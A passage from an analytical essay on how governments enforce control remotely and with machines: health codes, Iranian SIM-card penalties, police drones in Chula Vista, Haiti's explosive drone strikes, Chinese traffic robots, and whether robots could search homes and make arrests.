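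The code also made guards less likely to refuse. The spokeswoman in South Korea could shame a soldier during martial law because they both knew why he was there. A guard at Zhengzhou station saw only that a passenger's code was red, so he could help suppress a protest without knowing there was one. If the passenger said she was healthy and officials were trying to stop a protest, he had good reason to think that she was making excuses and that letting her through might spread a disease.

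The secret came out when customers compared their codes on the messaging app WeChat. Zhang Zhihao's *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (2022) reports that a national health official said codes were for epidemic control only. Even so, some customers' codes turned red again about three weeks after the punishments. Many said theirs went green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Some people managed to protest despite the codes. Thornton writes that local police and men in white shirts beat many of them, sending dozens to hospital.

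### When a remote penalty works

These cases suggest three conditions for penalties without contact. The authorities must know whom to penalise, that person must still need something the state controls, and the person must be unable to borrow or replace it easily.

| Penalty | How the authorities identify the person | What the person loses | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning through Nazer | Number plate | The car, if police impound it | Another car, a lift or a bus |
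| Deactivated SIM card | Name registered to the card | Phone service, online banking and education | A relative's phone, for some uses |
| Red health code | List of bank customers | Trains and entry to public places | Almost none while staff checked every code |

A French tax letter meets all three conditions, since the owner of an undeclared pool can't easily move to a house the tax office doesn't know about.

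Iran's use of SIM cards shows how effective a remote penalty can be. In June 2025 the authorities deactivated the cards of journalists and human rights defenders, apparently for criticising the government online. They needed no court order. People told the UN mission that, to get their service back, they had to delete posts, publish material supporting the government or take down their profiles. In an earlier round, in September 2024, the victims also had to report to the security agencies for interrogation, so officers didn't have to find them.

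The second condition depends on whether anyone refuses the person. If the government orders clinics to turn away unveiled women but a receptionist lets them in, the government doesn't control access to that clinic. In Zhengzhou, the staff at the gates followed the colour of the health code, while some of the guards at Tehran's checkpoints ignored a violation they could see.

A person can also start to depend on the state for something they used to do without it. Many Iranian women already ride motorcycles, although the police have not given them licences. On 6 December 2026 Iran announced plans to license them, and the police chief said he expected them to wear the hijab (The National's *Iranian women granted motorcycle licences* (2026)). Many women will welcome the change, because riding without a licence left them in a legal grey area. But a licence would also give the police something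 they could later threaten to take away.

Suppose Dana, the courier who lives on cash, moved to Tehran and cycled with her hair uncovered. An informant using Nazer would have no number plate to enter, and Dana has no phone to receive a warning. Even if a camera matched her face to an old photograph, she would meet only the first condition, because a court could fine her but couldn't collect the money remotely.

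She would have fared much worse in Zhengzhou in 2022. Without a phone, she would have had no green code to show, so officials could have kept her out without knowing her name or turning her code red. Iran sends its penalty texts to people someone has picked out, and misses anyone the system can't identify. Requiring everyone to prove they are allowed in stops unidentified people automatically. It is also far more expensive, because every entrance needs a guard or a locked gate, and it delays everyone who has done nothing wrong.

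The government could reach Dana more easily through the market traders who pay her. If they need licences for their stalls, it could threaten to revoke the licence of anyone who deals with her, as it does with cafes that serve unveiled women. It would still need an informant or a camera to learn which traders deal with her.

### Whether exclusion is coercion enough

Someone who worries about remote penalties could reply that Dana's bicycle and cash matter very little, because almost everyone eventually needs a home, a doctor or a long journey. A government that controlled access to all three could make a person's life unbearable while leaving her free to walk the streets. She might then give in, as the Iranian journalists did when they deleted their posts, without anyone touching her.

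This pressure can be very strong in Iranian prisons. According to the mission's 2026 report, the authorities denied women prisoners family visits and access to a medical clinic for not wearing the headscarf. Prisoners are already identified, depend on the prison for nearly everything, and can't go to another doctor.

Outside prison, a penalized person can get help from others. A sister can rent a flat in her own name, collect a prescription or lend her phone, and a landlord may accept cash without asking for papers. Help is easier to find when many people need it. Pariya Senyari, a shopkeeper in central Tehran, told AFP that she now sells crop tops and short skirts to younger women, though she keeps long coats in the window to avoid trouble. She can make a living from these customers because there are so many of them, while a few hundred blacklisted people scattered across a country would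 be a much less attractive market.

Governments can punish the helpers too, as the authorities in Xinjiang did when they detained Aylin's mother and brother over a SIM card. But a government then has to find out who is helping whom and send someone to detain them, so the penalty is no longer remote.

Help of this kind also costs money, and it makes the excluded person dependent on whoever provides it. A landlord who knows that a tenant can't rent elsewhere can charge her more or threaten to report her. Some needs are also much harder to meet informally. A relative can fetch Dana's antibiotics, but if she needs an operation, she has to go to the hospital herself, where staff may ask for her name.

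## Sending a drone or robot instead of an officer

A government has to send someone or something to Dana to search her room or jail her, and a ruler short of loyal police might prefer to send a machine. Police drones in the United States already go to emergency calls ahead of patrol cars, and robots direct traffic in Chinese cities. Haiti's government has killed more than a thousand people with explosive drones.

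### Drones that arrive before the patrol car

Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, began sending drones to emergency calls in October 2018, according to Police1's *DFR in action*. The City of Chula Vista says an officer in an operations centre listens to the calls live and can launch a drone before anyone dispatches a patrol car. The drone streams video to the phones of the officers on their way.

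DroneXL (2026) reports that by 8 May 2026 the drones had flown to more than 25,000 calls and reached 17,170 of them before any officer. When they arrived first, they took 97 seconds on average. That average overstates their speed because it leaves out the calls where a patrol car got there sooner. In 2024, drones took about 3.5 minutes on average to reach urgent calls and patrol cars took nearly 8 minutes, according to GovTech.

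On 4,629 calls, about 18 per cent, no patrol officer had to go because the drone had either resolved the situation or shown that there was nothing to respond to, such as when a reported fight has already broken up. The share was higher at first. Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020) reported 589 such calls among roughly the first 2,500, or nearly 24 per cent. Officers still had to make all 4,138 arrests to which the drones contributed.

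Results elsewhere vary widely. According to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*, drones in a Los Angeles pilot handled 10 per cent of calls without an officer, while those in another department handled 41 per cent. Much of the difference may come from which calls the drones answer, since a noise complaint is easier to close from the air than a burglary.

In the imaginary city with a million passers-by a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent created work for 53 teams. If drones closed 18 per cent of those alerts, about 43 teams would be enough. That is a useful reduction, but a ruler would still need police to handle the remaining alerts.

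Police drone programmes have become much easier to start in the United States. Police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight, and the agency simplified the application process in April 2025. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* counts more than 950 waivers in the following eight months, compared with 976 from 2018 until the change, according to the digital rights group EFF. In August 2025 the Trump administration also proposed loosening the line-of-sight rule, according to Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*.

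Many agencies with a waiver may not have started flying. CJTTEC, which evaluates technology for criminal justice agencies, estimates that 1,700 agencies use drones but only several dozen send them out as first responders. Las Vegas has one of the largest programmes, with 75 drones and 13 rooftop launch sites. NationGraph reports that the Las Vegas programme made 10,000 flights in 2025 and expected to make 20,000 in 2026.

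### What a drone can do on arrival

A drone can follow someone a fixed camera would lose. Suppose a camera recognises Dana cycling through a junction at 15 kilometres an hour, and a drone arrives 97 seconds later. By then she has gone about 400 metres. If she is on an open street, the pilot has a good chance of finding her and can guide officers to her as she moves. If she has gone into a covered market, the pilot has to guess which exit she will use, and the drone can't wait long because a small drone's battery usually lasts less than an hour.

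Police can also speak to people through drones. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Chula Vista used drones to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). A pilot could order Dana to stop in the same way, but she could ignore the order and keep cycling.

Some drones can fly indoors. Police1 says that Chula Vista uses them to help clear buildings, which means checking rooms for people who might be a danger to officers. A drone of this kind filmed Yahya Sinwar in his armchair. But these drones can't lift a mattress, take an identity card out of someone's pocket or hold a person until a police car arrives.

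### Haiti's explosive drones

Since March 2025 Haiti's security forces have used quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) to attack the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) reports that the UN attributes the strikes to a task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé. The task force has support from Vectus Global, a private military company founded by Erik Prince, who earlier founded the security company Blackwater. Operators watch live video from the drones and control both the flight and the weapon, so people still decide whom to attack.

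Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang. On 20 September 2025 a gang leader in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood was preparing to give presents to local children at his birthday celebration when a drone exploded near the venue. It killed ten people who were not in the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12.

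The UN's office in Haiti, BINUH, also monitors the killings. Figures in its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) allow a rough comparison between drones and ground forces for January to March 2026.

| | Ground operations | Drone operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People killed | 626 | about 523 |
| Residents outside the gangs among them | 155 | 41 |
| Residents as a share of the dead | 25% | 8% |

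The drone total is all deaths in security operations minus those in ground operations, so it may include some people killed from helicopters. On these figures, bystanders made up a smaller share of the people killed by drones than of those killed in ground operations. But it can be hard to tell a gang member from a neighbour after an explosion, and BINUH had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigations. The number of residents killed or injured by drones has since fallen from 69 in that quarter to at least 14 between July and September.

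The UN human rights office said that some or even most of the strikes could be described as targeted killings, and that police operations against individuals should aim only at "arrest and detention" (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026, *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*). An explosive drone can't take a prisoner, so the operator can only attack the person on the screen or let them go. Human Rights Watch knows of no other country where police have repeatedly used armed quadcopters. Arrest was less of an issue in Israel's strikes on Iranian commanders, because they took place in a war between states.

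### Whether Haiti regained territory

A report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), found that drone strikes forced gang leaders to move constantly. In early 2026 gangs withdrew from several neighbourhoods, and some schools and street markets reopened. BINUH attributes these changes to security operations in general, including ground fighting that killed hundreds of people.

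Some gang members had only moved to areas their allies controlled. Between July and September they regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, two of the neighbourhoods they had been driven from, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). A Haitian human rights group found that the authorities had cut the number of security personnel in the farming community of Kenscoff by 60 per cent before gangs killed at least 164 people there. ABC News' *New human rights report unveils details, blames police for recent massacre* (2026) adds that the gangs had used their own drones to watch the police.

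The government made more progress late in the year, when many more troops arrived. On 19 November police began the first significant operation in Martissant since gangs took the district five years earlier, according to El Nuevo Día's *Haití lanza operativo para expulsar a pandillas de corredor crucial* (2026). The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) reports that they used explosive drones and about a dozen armoured vehicles. Two weeks later Haitian police, Vectus Global and some of the 2,500 troops El Salvador had sent retook a power plant and the coastguard headquarters in nearby Carrefour.

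Drones may have made these advances much safer. The police said they killed at least 54 suspected gang members in Martissant without losing an officer. Still, the drones had been in use for 20 months by then, and gangs had continued to hold both districts.

Killing gang members doesn't by itself give the government control of a neighbourhood. The gangs can tax street traders, search residents' phones and punish people who disobey them because their members are there every day. A drone could kill a man collecting tolls, but it couldn't reopen Carrefour's police station, where no officer had worked for more than three years. Jannine Jean-Baptiste, who fled her home in the capital in 2024 and is cautious about going back, says in WSOC-TV's *Haitians dare to dream of new life* that she has seen gangs return as soon as patrols leave.

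Haiti also made up for its shortage of police with foreign soldiers and contractors. A ruler who doubts his own officers could do the same without waiting for better robots. Foreigners have fewer ties to the people they are sent to control, but their own government or employer can call them home.

### Police robots in Chinese cities

China's police robots look more ambitious, but those in routine service have very little authority. Hangzhou put 15 on traffic duty on 1 May 2026, according to the Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels. It signals to traffic with mechanical arms and can politely warn e-bike riders it sees without helmets. The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* reports that the robots can't stop anyone, by design.

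The developer, SUPCON, says the robots work without remote control between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., moving between preset positions while police monitor them from a central platform. Rain and strong sunlight can interfere with the cameras and radar. The company told eWeek (*China's Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings*) that the robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. If 5 per cent of the 170,000 warnings were wrong, about 8,500 warnings went to people who didn't deserve them. A mistaken spoken warning matters little, but such errors would matter a great deal if the robots could detain people.

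SUPCON had nearly 50 robots in about eight cities and expected close to 200 by the end of 2026. Chen Sanchuan, a Hangzhou traffic officer, told China Daily (2026) that the robots take over repetitive work while people keep the duties that need judgement. The same article mentions a robot in a high-visibility uniform in Kashgar, one of the Xinjiang cities whose residents appeared in the platform's lists.

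Five robots began patrolling a busy square in Chengdu alongside police officers in June 2025. They worked in pairs, changed over every two or three hours and sent pictures and alerts to a command centre, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2025). Like London's cameras, the robots rely on nearby officers to act on an alert.

Chinese companies displayed humanoid robots for riot control and law enforcement at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, according to OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026). Robots at trade shows have a flat floor, a planned routine and engineers nearby, so a display is weak evidence of how they would cope with a crowd that fought back.

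Africanews' *Salvadoran forces in Haiti secure critical infrastructure from gangs* (2026) reports that video of the December assault on Carrefour shows soldiers using a robotic dog. The robot accompanied a large force of soldiers rather than replacing them.

### Searching a house by machine

Suppose police want to search Dana's room for the notes she carries and then arrest her. The table lists the main physical tasks and whether machines have done them outside a laboratory.

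| Task | Shown outside a laboratory? |
| --- | --- |
| Reach the house and watch the exits | Yes, by police drones |
| Order people to come out | Yes, through a loudspeaker |
| Open or break down a door | Yes, by remotely operated bomb-disposal robots |
| Climb stairs and look round rooms | Yes, by a remotely operated police robot |
| Open drawers and move belongings | Partly, by robots tidying homes |
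| Check an identity card | Partly, if the person shows it to a camera |
| Feel for paper hidden in clothes or a mattress | Apparently not |
| Search and handcuff someone who resists | Apparently not |
| Take a prisoner to a cell and guard them | Apparently not without people |

Massachusetts state police used several of these abilities in a real standoff in March 2024, when an armed man barricaded himself in a house in Barnstable. They sent in Roscoe, a four-legged robot controlled by officers outside. It checked the two main floors, then found the man in the basement. He knocked it over, and it got up and followed him upstairs, where he knocked it over again and shot it. The robot may have saved an officer's life, but police still had to use tear gas and arrest the man themselves.

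Robots are getting better at handling household objects. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms, and putting things away in drawers, in homes that were not in their training data. A police search is harder in one respect, because somebody may have hidden the object. The robot would have to detect that a book is slightly too thick or that a floorboard is loose.

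A search also involves many small actions. If a robot has to handle 200 objects and succeeds with each 99 per cent of the time, it has a 13 per cent chance of handling them all without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. The robot can pick up a book it drops, but it may not detect that it overlooked a note inside.

Arresting Dana would be harder still. A net-firing robot might stop her from leaving, but somebody would then have to untangle her, check that she was breathing properly and put her in a car.

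### Pilots, mechanics and guards

Remotely operated machines let police do some of their work indoors. Chula Vista has 46 drones, which police pilots fly from workstations while listening to emergency calls, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*. Western City reports that the first pilots were officers on light duty who could not work in the field.

This could be a significant advantage for a ruler worried about refusal. A pilot in a distant office would hear someone like the South Korean spokeswoman only if the machine had a microphone, and even then could turn the sound off. The ruler could also choose a small number of pilots for their loyalty and have supervisors watch their screens. But those pilots would be very hard to replace if they refused.

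Machines also need people to charge, repair and load them, which can be dangerous. Reuters (2026) reports that two Haitian police officers died in August 2025 when an explosive drone accidentally went off at their base.

Holding prisoners takes far more people than flying drones. On 2 December 2026 the UN-backed force in Haiti announced that it had arrested 40 suspected gang members in one operation and handed a minor to child protection authorities, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026). Each of the 40 needs a cell, food and someone to guard them. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If one post could cover 20 prisoners, holding 100,000 people who live as Dana does would take about 21,000 guards. Cameras and electronic locks could reduce that number, but someone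 still has to come in when a prisoner falls ill or attacks a cellmate.

### How soon robots could do the rest

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for a robot able to run a household on its own was about five years. He argued that robots could start work once they were useful at a few tasks, then learn from the experience, and that they could also draw on the general knowledge in models trained on text and pictures. Levine has a commercial interest in optimism because his company sells this technology, but his work there also gives him a close view of its progress.

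Officials in Shenzhen also want robots to help with drunk-driving checks and the early handling of accident scenes, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*. MERICS's *Embodied AI* argues that China's large industrial robotics sector and its lead in electric vehicles give it an edge in making such robots, although the robots still depend heavily on Nvidia's chips and software.

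Rodney Brooks expects the gap to last much longer. He co-founded iRobot, which made robot vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were training robots largely on videos of people working, which contain no record of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them constantly when they handle things. Brooks also considered large walking robots dangerous because of the energy they use to stay upright, and advised people to stay at least three metres away from them, which is much farther than an arrest allows.

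Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have too little training data. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable amount of data to learn from. Goldberg thinks conventional engineering can get robots working sooner, so that they can collect the missing data on the job. Levine makes a similar argument, but Goldberg expects the process to take longer.

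Brooks's objections apply most strongly to a robot that has to search a home carefully and arrest someone without hurting them. His point about touch would matter less to a government willing to smash furniture, and his point about safety would matter less to one that didn't care whether Dana was injured. Such a government could also use robots to break down the door and pin her to the floor, and leave the rest to a few trusted officers. It might have useful machines years before anyone could sell a robot safe enough to do housework.
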